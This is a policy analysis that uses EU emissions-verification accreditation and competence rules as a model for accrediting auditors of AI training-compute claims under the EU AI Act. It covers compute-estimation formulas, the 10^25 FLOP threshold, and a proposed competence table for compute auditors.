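# Accreditation and competence rules for auditors of AI training compute: what emissions verification offers

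## What a compute claim says and how emissions reports are verified

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. People write totals for the largest models as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. A compute claim is a developer's statement that a model used a certain amount of training compute or stayed below a legal threshold. In the European Union, some legal duties depend on this figure, which the developer calculates itself.

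The EU already faced a similar problem with greenhouse gases. Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which started in 2005, factories, power plants and airlines must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Operators calculate their own emissions and have a reason to underreport them. The EU therefore requires a private verifier to check each annual report, and public bodies decide which verifiers are qualified. Compute auditors (independent bodies that check compute claims) would also need some system for deciding who is qualified, and the emissions rules are a detailed precedent that has been in use for years.

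### Two ways to count the operations

Training means feeding a model data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For a language model the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describes two common ways of counting training operations. Providers are the companies that put these models, the kind behind chatbots, on the EU market.

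The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model computes its output, and in roughly four more when the training software works out the adjustments. That makes six, so:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The approximation holds for large dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, the full parameter count would give too high a total. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

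The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. Another of the Commission's examples is a run of 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The product is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (6.5 × 10²³ in the guidelines).

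U is model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips never work at their peak for long, because they spend part of any run waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 24 days. At 50% utilisation the run comes to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 45% it comes to 9.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's legal threshold. An outsider could check the number of chips, the dates and the peak speed against invoices, logs and data sheets, but utilisation is harder to check because the developer's own engineers calculate it.

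Developers often calculate utilization by dividing the operations that the model's design implies by the operations the chips could have done at full speed. The first number is the architecture-based estimate. If a developer works this way, its two estimates will agree perfectly because one is just the other rearranged.

This affects the main check proposed so far. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report both estimates, since a large gap between them can point to an error or a false report. That seems right, but only if the utilisation figure comes from a separate source, such as performance counters on the chips. Honest estimates also differ. The study reproduces a comparison of 23 estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, in which the two methods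 differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, give or take 0.68. An auditor would therefore learn very little from a gap of that size.

Number formats can also cause errors in a claim. The Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever their precision, but halving the precision typically doubles the operations a chip performs per second, as Erben and colleagues note. If a developer trains in an 8-bit format but enters the chip's 16-bit peak speed with the same utilisation percentage, the claimed total will be about half the true one.

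### What goes into the total

Neither formula settles which operations belong in the count. For a model near the legal threshold, the European Commission asks for the cumulative amount: as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Some of its specific rulings are:

- Compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters always counts.
- Generating synthetic training data (text written by another model, say) counts if the data are not publicly accessible, and discarded data count too. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include all 100.
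- Generating synthetic data that anyone can access need not count.
- Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a separate "reward model" that grades the main model's answers need not count.
- Recomputing intermediate results to save memory need not count either, even though the chips really do the work.

Reasonable people disagree about which activities to count. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the generation of reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. An auditor can't make such distinctions from a record of chip use alone. Someone has to establish what each job on the cluster was for, which requires knowledge of how developers train models as well as arithmetic.

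### The 10²⁵ threshold and the duties behind it

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under its Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is then classified as a model with systemic risk. As Erben and colleagues set out, its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers must also document their training compute.

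The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. A compute claim can therefore be a forecast. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main phase of training begins that a model will meet the threshold, because they plan before committing that much money to chips. They suggest that the notification include the training duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, which are roughly the inputs to the two formulas.

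A model that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to fall under the classification, but its provider can argue that it should not, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold. Still, a provider that credibly stays under the threshold avoids the presumption, so providers are tempted to report a low number.

A regulation amending the EU AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly gives companies more time to meet the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which are a separate category from general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does remove the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, which affects those models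 but not how to count compute. The guidance on counting, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), appears to predate the amendments, as it is dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives 18 July 2026, but only the year differs, so this looks more like an error than a new edition.

The consequences of getting it wrong did change in 2026. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

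### A low number and a missing number

A developer can mislead the authorities about compute by understating the amount used in a declared training run, or by not declaring the run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because their remedies have little in common.

When a developer under-reports a run, the auditor has a document to test. The auditor can compare the two estimates, ask for the records behind them, or seek usage data from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Some claims can be checked without knowing the utilisation, because the compute used cannot exceed the chips' peak capacity over the whole run (N × L × H). In the illustration above, this ceiling is 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the auditor would need to know the real utilisation. If the developer had used the same chips for only ten days, the ceiling would be about 8.5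 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the claim to be under the threshold would hold at any utilisation. This assumes that the developer reported all the chips and all the days, and that the auditor had the right peak speed for the number format.

An auditor has no compute claim to check when a training run is undeclared. Erben and colleagues list other ways to detect such runs: identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and a search for models that perform suspiciously well for their stated compute. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements, and note that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to obtain cloud companies' data.

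The two failures can be hard to tell apart. If a developer declares the main phase of training but leaves out a large later phase, this is formally an omission from a declared run, but the auditor will notice it only if the engagement covers everything that went into the model. A claim to be *below* a threshold is therefore harder to check than a claim to have used a given amount on a given cluster, because the first depends on nothing being left out.

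Emissions verification deals mainly with the first failure. A verifier does check that a report is complete, including whether a factory has left out one of its boilers. But a factory that files no report has no verifier, so the authorities have to find it.

### How the EU ETS checks an emissions report

The rules for checking emissions reports are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), amended in 2020 and 2024. Well before any audit, the operator of a plant or airline draws up a monitoring plan, which sets out how it will determine its emissions. A public body called the competent authority approves the plan. The operator then monitors its emissions for the year under that plan and compiles an annual report.

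Next the operator contracts a verifier. The verifier must be independent of both the operator and the competent authority, act in the public interest and approach the report with professional scepticism. It assesses whether the report is complete, whether the operator followed the approved plan, and whether the data are free from material misstatements. It must record any breach of the monitoring rules it finds in the verification report, even if the authority had approved the plan. The competent authority then receives the verified report. A national accreditation body must accredit the verifier before it can do this work and supervises it afterwards.

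Under these rules, a misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, beyond the permitted measurement uncertainty. The materiality level is the size above which misstatements, alone or added together, count as material. The verifier must provide reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of assurance, expressed as a positive opinion that the report is free from material misstatement.

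### Where the comparison is weak from the start

The biggest difference is the monitoring plan. An emissions verifier checks whether the operator followed the plan and whether the resulting numbers are right. The regulation has a separate term, "non-conformity", for a departure from the plan. A compute auditor could barely use the concept. The European Commission's guidelines let providers choose any estimation method, provided that in their "best judgement" the result is accurate to within 30%. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, encourages informal contact during training, but the annex on compute does not provide for advance approval of the method.

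Measurement is also less settled for compute than for emissions. The emissions rules specify the permissible measurement uncertainty. An engineer can calibrate a gas meter against a reference instrument, but no such instrument exists for utilisation. Erben and colleagues found no standardised method for measuring compute across different architectures and ways of training.

A standard could in principle fill the gap, but not soon. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. At that pace, a standard on measuring compute requested now would arrive around 2030.

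A training run also leaves less to inspect than a factory does. A verifier who doubts a factory's figures from last year can look at the same boilers and meters this year, but a training run happens only once. When it ends, the developer uses the chips for other work, and the evidence consists of whatever records it chose to keep. Erben and colleagues suspect that companies' internal compute estimates are less formally documented and less traceable than a regulator would need. They advise providers to keep comprehensive records for a possible review, though they would not require detailed logs at the outset.

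## Who accredits the verifiers: the EU's chain of supervision

A public authority that receives a verified emissions report usually hasn't seen the factory's meters or logs, so it relies on the verifier's judgement. In the EU, a national accreditation body decides whether a verifier is competent and checks that it stays competent. Accreditation bodies from other countries assess the national body, and its own government has to step in if it fails.

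The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) covers accreditation in general, including that of medical laboratories, product certifiers and emissions verifiers. The European Commission's 2018 verification regulation adds rules for the EU ETS.

### From application to certificate

An engineering firm in Germany that wants to verify emissions reports from cement works must apply to DAkkS, the German accreditation body. Each member state appoints a single accreditation body, or uses another state's if running its own makes no economic sense. A firm can apply abroad only if no body at home offers the accreditation it needs, or if the home body hasn't passed the required evaluation. Accreditation bodies are non-profit and may not compete with one another, so the firm can't shop around for a lenient one.

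The firm submits its verification procedures, its competence criteria, the results of applying those criteria to its own staff, and its records on impartiality. DAkkS appoints an assessment team, which reviews the documents and visits the firm's office to read a representative sample of its verification files. The team also watches the firm's staff do a real verification to judge their competence, which is called witnessing. It must see a representative number of staff and a representative part of the work for which the firm seeks accreditation. DAkkS can witness a firm that is not yet accredited because the firm needs accreditation only by the time it issues the verification report.

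Witnessing is expensive, but reading files is a poor substitute because a file shows only the checks that the verifier's staff recorded. An assessor on site can also see what they didn't check, or that they accepted a weak explanation from the plant's engineer. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of European accreditation bodies, states in its mandatory document on accrediting EU ETS verifiers that training and experience don't prove competence on their own (EA, 2022). The document includes an annex on how witnessing and file review should together cover the industries in which a verifier works.

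If the team finds shortcomings, the firm must correct them by a deadline, and DAkkS can ask for proof or return to check. The people who carried out the assessment may not decide on the application. The certificate lists the groups of activities for which the firm may issue reports and is valid for at most five years.

### Surveillance, complaints and sanctions

DAkkS must check the firm every year, starting within 12 months of issuing the certificate. Each check includes another office visit and more witnessing. It reassesses the firm before the certificate expires and can carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time. The firm has to report significant changes in its status or operations immediately.

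Supervision also depends on the competent authorities. The European Commission set a yearly calendar for exchanging information:

- By 15 November, the verifier tells the accreditation body which verifications it has planned, where and when they will happen, and who will be on each team.
- By 31 December, the accreditation body sends a work programme to the competent authorities of the countries concerned, including the dates on which it expects to witness.
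- By 1 June, it reports the results of its surveillance, the complaints it received and its response to them.
- Once a year, the competent authority sends back relevant results from its own checks of emissions reports, along with any complaints about the verifier.

Operators, authorities and other interested parties can complain about a verifier to its accreditation body. Within three months, the accreditation body must hear the verifier, decide whether the complaint is valid, act on it and reply. If a competent authority reports that a verifier has broken the rules, the accreditation body must treat the report as a complaint, so the same steps and deadline apply.

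This seems well worth copying for compute. When an authority finds an error in an audited compute claim, the error is evidence about the auditor as well as the developer, and somebody should be obliged to follow it up. Three months is slow, though, compared with the two weeks developers get to notify the Commission.

The sanctions all concern the accreditation itself. The accreditation body can suspend it, narrow it or withdraw it whenever a verifier fails to meet the requirements. It *must* suspend or narrow the accreditation after a serious breach, after persistent failures, or if the verifier breaks the body's own specific terms. Withdrawal is mandatory in these cases:

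- The verifier hasn't fixed the problem that led to a suspension.
- A senior manager, or someone on the verification staff, has been found guilty of fraud.
- The verifier deliberately gave false information or concealed information.

A decision takes effect as soon as the accreditation body notifies the verifier, which can appeal. Fines are not among these measures.

Accreditation bodies must publish sanctions on verifiers in a database. EA's *Guide on the publication of data on accredited verifiers* (2021) treats a sanction's date and duration as important details and recommends publishing whether the verifier itself requested the sanction, but does not call for publishing the reasons.

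Many suspensions are voluntary, meaning that the suspended body asked for them. Voluntary suspensions make up much of Belgium's public list, which the economics ministry, FPS Economy, maintains. ANAB, an American accreditation body, gives "voluntary" as the reason for most of its recent suspensions of firms that certify management systems. A long list of suspensions is therefore weak evidence of strict supervision.

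The clearest examples of suspensions against a firm's will come from outside emissions verification, though the accreditation bodies involved work under the same 2008 regulation. In June 2023 the Irish accreditation body audited the National Standards Authority of Ireland, a state certifier, and found non-conformities. On 11 July it suspended some of the certifier's functions, according to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). The certifier could still audit quality and environmental management systems if it met certain criteria.

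The Greek accreditation body moved even faster in 2025. It carried out an emergency inspection of Terra Cert, which certifies organic products, on 28 and 29 July, and decided on 11 August to suspend it for six months. The company had asked for a second postponement that same day, the Greek news outlet Parapolitika reported.

So accreditation bodies sometimes act against the firms they supervise, even state-owned ones. It is less clear whether they would act against compute auditors. If only two or three firms could audit a training run, an accreditation body might hesitate to suspend one because developers could be left with nobody to hire.

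### Who checks the accreditation body

An accreditation body may not offer the same services as verifiers, advise them or own shares in them. Its tasks must also be clearly separate from those of the competent authority, so the authority that relies on the reports does not choose who is qualified to verify them.

Under the European Commission's rules, an accreditation body's assessment team must include someone who knows how the relevant industry monitors its emissions and can assess a verifier's work in that industry. It also needs someone who knows the national legislation. Assessors must know data auditing or have access to someone who does. Teams can also bring in technical experts, who work under the lead assessor's direction.

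Accreditation bodies undergo peer evaluation, a periodic assessment by assessors from other accreditation bodies. EA organises these evaluations and is the only organisation the Commission recognises for this purpose. The evaluators review documents, examine the management system at the body's office and watch it assess its own clients. A task force then studies their report and makes a recommendation to a council, where the accreditation bodies that have signed EA's mutual recognition agreement vote on the outcome. Evaluations normally take place every four years. UKAS, the British accreditation body, went through one remotely in a week, with a team of 13.

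According to EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), EA carried out 17 evaluations in 2025, which took 1,123 working days, and found 106 non-conformities, or about six per evaluation. From 2021 to 2025, it carried out 85 evaluations and suspended one accreditation body.

In March 2021 EA suspended the status of Ukraine's accreditation body for inspection and product certification (EA, 2021). The suspension did not involve emissions verification. The council decided to lift it at its October meeting that year, according to EA.

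One suspension in 85 evaluations could mean that accreditation bodies usually fix their problems in time. It could also mean that they go easy on each other, since the evaluators work for bodies that will be evaluated themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the published decisions can give very little detail. EA's *Decisions by the MAC for ESYD, the Greek NAB* lists the fields in which the Greek body keeps its status and the date of its next evaluation, but no findings.

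Evaluators are also scarcest in validation and verification, the field most relevant here. EA had 182 evaluators at the end of 2025, including trainees, but only about 15 in this field, or 0.56 for each of the 27 accreditation bodies that have signed up for it. EA calls this ratio its most critical. On a four-year cycle, these evaluators would need to cover about seven bodies a year, which sounds feasible but leaves little room for specialists. Demand is also growing, with accreditations in the field, which is broader than the EU ETS, rising from 188 in 2023 to 287 in 2025.

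EA can suspend an accreditation body from its agreement, but it can't reorganise one. If a body fails to meet its obligations, the member state must take corrective action and inform the Commission.

### Recognition across borders

Member states must accept verifiers accredited by any national body that has passed peer evaluation, so the German firm can verify a cement works in Spain without a second accreditation. DAkkS remains responsible for supervising the firm, though it can ask the Spanish body to carry out surveillance on its behalf. States must also accept accreditations from a body whose peer evaluation is still under way, as long as EA hasn't found any non-compliance so far.

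The EU ETS had no such common system in its early years. The directive set general criteria for verification, but member states approved verifiers under their own arrangements, so approval in one country didn't guarantee acceptance in another. The first common regulation, in 2012, introduced shared requirements and mutual recognition. Its *Chapter IV Accreditation* already contained the rules on suspension.

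A state may still let a different authority certify individuals as verifiers, a national practice that predates the reform. The state must first document that this authority is as credible as an accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation.

EA's agreement also extends beyond the EU, and its 44 signatories include the accreditation bodies of Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. Accredia's *The impact of Brexit on the EA Multilateral Agreement* (2019) reported that, when Britain was leaving the EU, EA stressed the importance of keeping UKAS as a member although it would no longer meet the criteria. UKAS was still a signatory in 2025. But EA explains that the legal duty to accept accreditations covers only bodies in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

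The EU now charges a levy on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, so it recently had to decide how to treat verifiers outside its borders. A verifier established outside the EU must request accreditation from an EU accreditation body, according to EA's *National Accreditation Bodies that intend to offer accreditation of verifiers*. Not every accreditation body has to take on this work. A list from EA (2026) has separate columns for bodies that intend to accredit verifiers in their own territory and bodies that will accredit verifiers in other countries.

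### Which bodies could accredit compute auditors

The carbon levy looks like a closer model for compute than the EU ETS, because many leading developers are American. For example, an audit firm in California could apply to DAkkS for accreditation, and DAkkS would send assessors to watch it audit a developer there.

The EU wouldn't need a new institution for this. The 2008 regulation applies to voluntary as well as compulsory accreditation, and the Commission can ask EA to develop a scheme for a particular sector. EA already evaluates accreditation bodies against ISO/IEC 17029, a general international standard for verification bodies, which could serve as a base.

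An accreditation body confirms that a firm can check whether something meets specified requirements. The main obstacle to accrediting compute auditors is that there is no standard yet for measuring training compute, so assessors would have little to assess them against. Accreditation for the carbon levy could also build on a related scheme, which compute auditing lacks. The levy's rules, published on EUR-Lex, match groups of activities to those in the EU ETS so that accreditation bodies can take existing accreditations into account.

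Biobanks, which store biological samples for research, show how long it can take to add a field. The relevant international standard dates from 2018. EA passed a resolution on biobanks in 2023 and has had trained evaluators since then, but it gave final approval only in May 2025. It plans to launch the agreement in October 2026, once at least two accreditation bodies have passed evaluation. That would be about three years from resolution to launch, even with a standard already written. A legal deadline might speed up the process for compute, but the compute scheme would start without a standard.

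American accreditation bodies such as ANAB could also do this. The United States has several, so an auditor could choose among them, which the German firm can't do. Under the 2008 regulation, EU authorities would not have to accept the result.

It's harder to say who would assess the auditors. An assessor watching a compute audit has to know whether the auditor should have questioned a utilisation figure, or noticed that a later phase of training was missing. The people who know this probably work mostly for AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers. Someone from a rival company can't be shown the details of a training run, and someone who recently left the audited company is hardly impartial.

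The existing rules let accreditation bodies share the few people who remain. One technical expert can serve on many assessment teams, and an accreditation body can ask another to carry out part of an assessment. A state can also rely entirely on another state's body. One or two bodies could therefore do the compute work for the whole EU. Such specialisation would not be unusual, since 17 of EA's 44 signatories haven't signed up for verification.

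### Peer evaluation with few peers

If only one accreditation body handled compute auditors, it would have no real peers to evaluate it. Evaluators from elsewhere could still check many things without knowing about AI, such as whether the people who assessed an auditor also decided on its accreditation, or whether the body followed up on complaints. But the European Commission also requires peer evaluators in the EU ETS to have competence specific to emissions trading, which they would normally acquire by assessing verifiers in their own country. A country without compute audits wouldn't train evaluators with the equivalent competence.

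The carbon-levy model would help somewhat, because an accreditation body in any member state could gain experience by accrediting American auditors. At least two bodies would have to do so regularly before either could evaluate the other. With so few experts available, the EU might have to choose between making this peer evaluation possible and concentrating the expertise in one place.

The number of audits would also be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that five auditors carry out ten compute audits a year between them. If assessors must observe each auditor at work once a year, they will attend five of the ten. This would be very thorough supervision, but a peer evaluator would occasionally need to attend too, to observe the assessor. The developer would then have three sets of outsiders looking at confidential details of its training run. Developers could reasonably object to this,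 since they have more secrets to protect than a cement works does.

### A dedicated supervisor instead

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of supervisor for auditors who check the safety and security claims of AI companies. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can punish firms. In the AI version, the government would give final approval to the standards, and the supervisor could revoke an auditor's accreditation or hold it accountable in other ways.

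A supervisor dedicated to compute would have clear advantages over the EU's chain. It could employ specialists permanently, whereas an accreditation body might need them for only a few weeks a year. It could also write the missing measurement standard and revise it as training methods change. If it had the power to impose fines, it could penalize a careless auditor without removing it from a market that needs it.

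The drawback is that one organisation would write the rules, check whether auditors follow them and punish those that don't. The EU deliberately separates these jobs and has the accreditation body's peers review its work. Government approval of standards is a weaker safeguard if the government has less expertise than the supervisor. An American supervisor's decisions also wouldn't bind the European Commission, so the EU would need its own supervisor or an agreement to recognise the American one's decisions.

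Brundage and colleagues also call for the "AI evaluation ecosystem" itself to establish an accreditation programme with several tiers of certification. This could probably start sooner than anything that needs legislation. But several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would be obvious candidates for accreditation. If they also ran the programme, they would be accrediting others for a service they provide themselves, which the 2008 regulation forbids.

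A dedicated supervisor seems the better fit for compute, mainly because a generalist would have so few audits to learn from. The EU could partly achieve this under existing law. For example, one accreditation body could hire a handful of permanent specialists and handle compute auditors for every member state. That body still couldn't fine anyone, and it would have to wait for someone else to write the standard.

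## What a verifier must know: competence rules and scopes of accreditation

Supervisors' criteria for judging the staff of EU ETS verifiers are in Articles 35 to 40 of the verification regulation. The European Commission defines competence there as "the ability to apply knowledge and skills to carry out an activity", so a verifier has to find out what its staff can do. The firm also needs the right scope of accreditation. If its certificate covers paper mills but not oil refineries, it may not issue a report for a refinery.

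### The people on a verification

In the EU ETS, the verifier is normally a firm, and auditors work for it. A lead auditor directs each verification and is responsible for it. The verifier adds other auditors and technical experts if the plant is complicated enough to need them. An independent reviewer, who must not be on the team, then checks the draft report and the evidence behind it.

An auditor must know the EU's emissions trading legislation and the relevant laws and guidelines of the country where the verification takes place. The European Commission also requires knowledge and experience of data auditing, which includes working out where errors are likely, choosing which data to sample, judging whether an error is material, and assessing the IT systems that process the figures. An auditor also needs knowledge and experience of how the industry monitors and reports its emissions, so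 an accountant who knows nothing about cement can't work as an auditor at a cement works, even with an engineer's help.

A lead auditor needs all of this and must also have shown they can lead a team. The independent reviewer needs a lead auditor's competence, the authority to review the work, and the ability to challenge missing or contradictory information. If the reviewer doesn't understand an issue, the verifier must bring in a technical expert.

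Technical experts know one subject in detail, but they also need a sufficient understanding of the law, data auditing and the verification process. They work under the direction of the lead auditor or the reviewer, who is fully responsible for their work, including any mistaken calculations.

Someone on the team must understand the technical side of monitoring at that type of plant, and someone must speak the language that the verification requires. One person can be the whole team if they meet all the requirements, but the reviewer must be someone else, so a verification takes at least two people. The verification report names everyone involved, including the reviewer and any experts.

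Before accepting a contract, the verifier must check that it can assemble such a team. According to EA, this check must also cover the reviewer. EA describes emissions verification as closer to data auditing than to auditing management systems. Compute auditing is probably closer to data auditing too, so a firm that certifies management systems wouldn't automatically be a good candidate to audit compute.

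### Demonstrated competence instead of diplomas

Neither Articles 35 to 40 nor EA's mandatory document requires a degree or a minimum number of years in the profession. However, EA considers qualifications and experience useful prerequisites, so a verifier may still ask for them.

The verifier writes its own competence criteria within the limits of the regulation. Some apply to all verification staff, and others are specific to a role and an activity group. Before the verifier designates someone as an auditor or lead auditor, an evaluator must watch that person work on site. The evaluator needs at least the competence of a lead auditor and a good knowledge of the verifier's evaluation methods. This internal check is separate from witnessing by the accreditation body.

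After that, EA specifies that the verifier must monitor everyone's performance once a year and observe them on site at least every three years. If someone falls short, the verifier must organise training or supervised work and keep monitoring that person until the problem is solved. Competence can also be partial, so a verifier might record that an auditor may handle only some of the activities in a group, or needs a technical expert's support for certain tasks.

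This approach suits a young field. If compute auditors needed ten years' experience of auditing AI developers, nobody would qualify, but an engineer who has run training clusters for three years might pass a practical test after learning some auditing.

The disadvantage is that the verifier sets the test, marks it, and earns money from the people who pass. Degrees and years of experience are cruder measures, but anyone can check them. For compute audits, an accreditation body could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a common exam for all firms. Many of the skills involve calculation, so the examiner can plant an error in a set of records and see who finds it.

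The first compute auditors would be hard to evaluate, because an evaluator needs a lead auditor's competence and has to observe a real audit, and at the start there would be no lead auditors and no audits. The nearest substitute would be a mock audit of a finished training run whose developer is willing to open its records.

### Activity groups for very different plants

The regulation's Annex I divides the work into 16 activity groups.

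Group 1a covers plants that burn only standard commercial fuels, and all but the largest plants that burn natural gas. At a gas-fired heating plant, the verifier mainly needs to check how much gas the plant burned and whether the operator used the right factors to calculate the emissions.

Group 5 covers the production of primary aluminium, which is made from ore. Besides carbon dioxide, smelters emit perfluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that form when conditions in the smelting cells go wrong. Perfluorocarbon emissions can't be calculated from fuel invoices, so the verifier has to understand the process well enough to judge an estimate based on operating data.

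Recycled aluminium is in group 4, with various other metals. The European Commission evidently grouped plants by how they produce their emissions and not just by what they sell. The groups also vary in breadth. Group 6 includes cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum, so accreditation for it is weak evidence that a firm knows glass furnaces. The rule that each team must include someone who understands the specific plant partly makes up for this.

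Groups 1a and 1b both cover burning fuel, but 1b has no restrictions on the fuel or the size of the plant. A firm can therefore start with the simpler cases in 1a and apply for 1b later.

### Adding a scope for new work

A verifier that wants to take on another type of work applies to its accreditation body for an extension of scope. The body must then check whether the verifier meets the requirements for the new activity. The EU has used activity groups in several ways to accommodate different kinds of work.

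**Group 98** mainly concerns free allowances. The EU gives some industrial plants part of their allowances for free, based on data such as how much they produce. A verifier needs group 98 as well as the group for the industry, and the team must include someone who understands free-allocation data. According to EA, these teams should have in-depth knowledge of a plant's normal operation and the typical capacity utilisation in its sector, and should be able to judge whether its efficiency techniques are state of the art. A compute auditor would need similar knowledge to judge whether a developer's claim of 35% utilisation is plausible for its cluster.

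**Group 1c** is for fuel suppliers. The European Commission added it when it amended the verification rules in May 2024, after the EU had decided to extend emissions trading to these suppliers. The first emissions that the amendment covers came less than eight months later. Suppliers report the emissions from fuel that their customers will burn, so the verifier has no boiler to inspect and instead checks how much fuel the supplier released and whether it went to sectors the rules cover. Experience with power plants doesn't help much with tracing fuel sales, which is probably why this work has its own group.

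*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets out a separate list of 11 scopes for the carbon border levy. Eight concern goods such as cement, hydrogen and crude steel. The other three are carbon capture, imported electricity and "indirect emissions", which come from generating the electricity that a factory uses.

A verifier that already works in the EU ETS can apply to extend its accreditation to the corresponding levy scopes. For cement, the European Commission lists EU ETS groups 1a, 1b, 6 and 98 as the counterparts. The accreditation body still has to decide whether the verifier meets the levy's requirements. Imported electricity and indirect emissions have no counterpart in the EU ETS, so existing accreditations don't help with them.

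Some staff requirements also differ. Lead auditors and independent reviewers must be able to communicate in English, and at least one auditor on the team must understand the language of the operator's documents. The reviewer, however, needs only the technical competence of an ordinary auditor.

The levy's accreditation rules took effect on 1 January 2026, ten days after publication. The European Commission could move this fast partly because accreditation bodies that had passed peer evaluation for the EU ETS were automatically exempt from a new one for up to four years. Compute auditing has no related scheme that covers chips or training methods, but the competence requirements for data auditing would carry over. The levy's data-auditing requirements are almost identical to those of the EU ETS, and little in them is specific to emissions. An experienced emissions verifier could therefore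 bring useful staff to a compute audit but would need to hire or train people to cover chips and training methods.

### An illustrative competence table for compute auditing

The table below illustrates how the EU ETS roles might look in compute auditing, and is not an existing proposal. It calls the two kinds of EU ETS auditor "team member" and "team leader", because a compute auditor is an organisation. "Accelerators" are the specialised chips developers use for training.

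| Role | What the person must know | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Team member | Data auditing, scheduler and billing logs, and which operations count | Compare a cluster's job records with the cloud invoice and explain any missing chip-hours |
| Team leader | Everything a team member knows, and enough about chips and training to question an expert | Plan the audit of a run with several phases, then lead a mock audit under observation |
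| Hardware expert | Accelerator performance and numerical precision, plus the basics of auditing | Find the error in a claim that uses the wrong peak speed for its number format |
| Training expert | Sparse models and reinforcement learning after pre-training, plus the basics of auditing | Calculate training compute from a sparse model's configuration file and from the logs of a reinforcement-learning phase |
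| Independent reviewer | Everything the team leader knows | Find the contradiction that an examiner has planted in a finished audit file |

**Scheduler and billing logs.** The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips and records which chips each job used and for how long. Suppose a cloud company's invoice shows 5.76 million H100 hours but the scheduler recorded only 5 million. At 50% utilisation, the recorded hours come to 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the invoiced hours to 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. The difference may be innocent, since chips can stand idle and failed experiments needn't count. To pass, a candidate would have to find the gap and establish what the chips were doing during the unrecorded hours.

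**Data auditing.** A random sample of job records can miss most of the compute used. If 50 of a cluster's 10,000 jobs used 90% of its compute, a random sample of 100 jobs would have about a 60% chance of including none of those 50. A trained data auditor would check all 50 and sample the rest.

**Accelerator performance and numerical precision.** An examiner could reuse the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 24 days at 45% utilisation and have the candidate find the number format in a configuration file. The run comes to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the format is 16-bit, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ if it is 8-bit and the utilisation refers to the 8-bit peak. Candidates would also need to read data sheets carefully, because an H100's advertised 16-bit speed doubles if half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, which is rare in training.

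**Sparse models.** These models use only some of their parameters for each token. Consider one with 10 billion parameters that it always uses and 128 "experts" (interchangeable blocks) of 3 billion each, of which it uses eight per token. It has 394 billion parameters in total, but only 34 billion are active at a time. With 50 trillion training tokens, the architecture-based formula gives these results:

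- With all the parameters, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far too high.
- With the active parameters, it is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.
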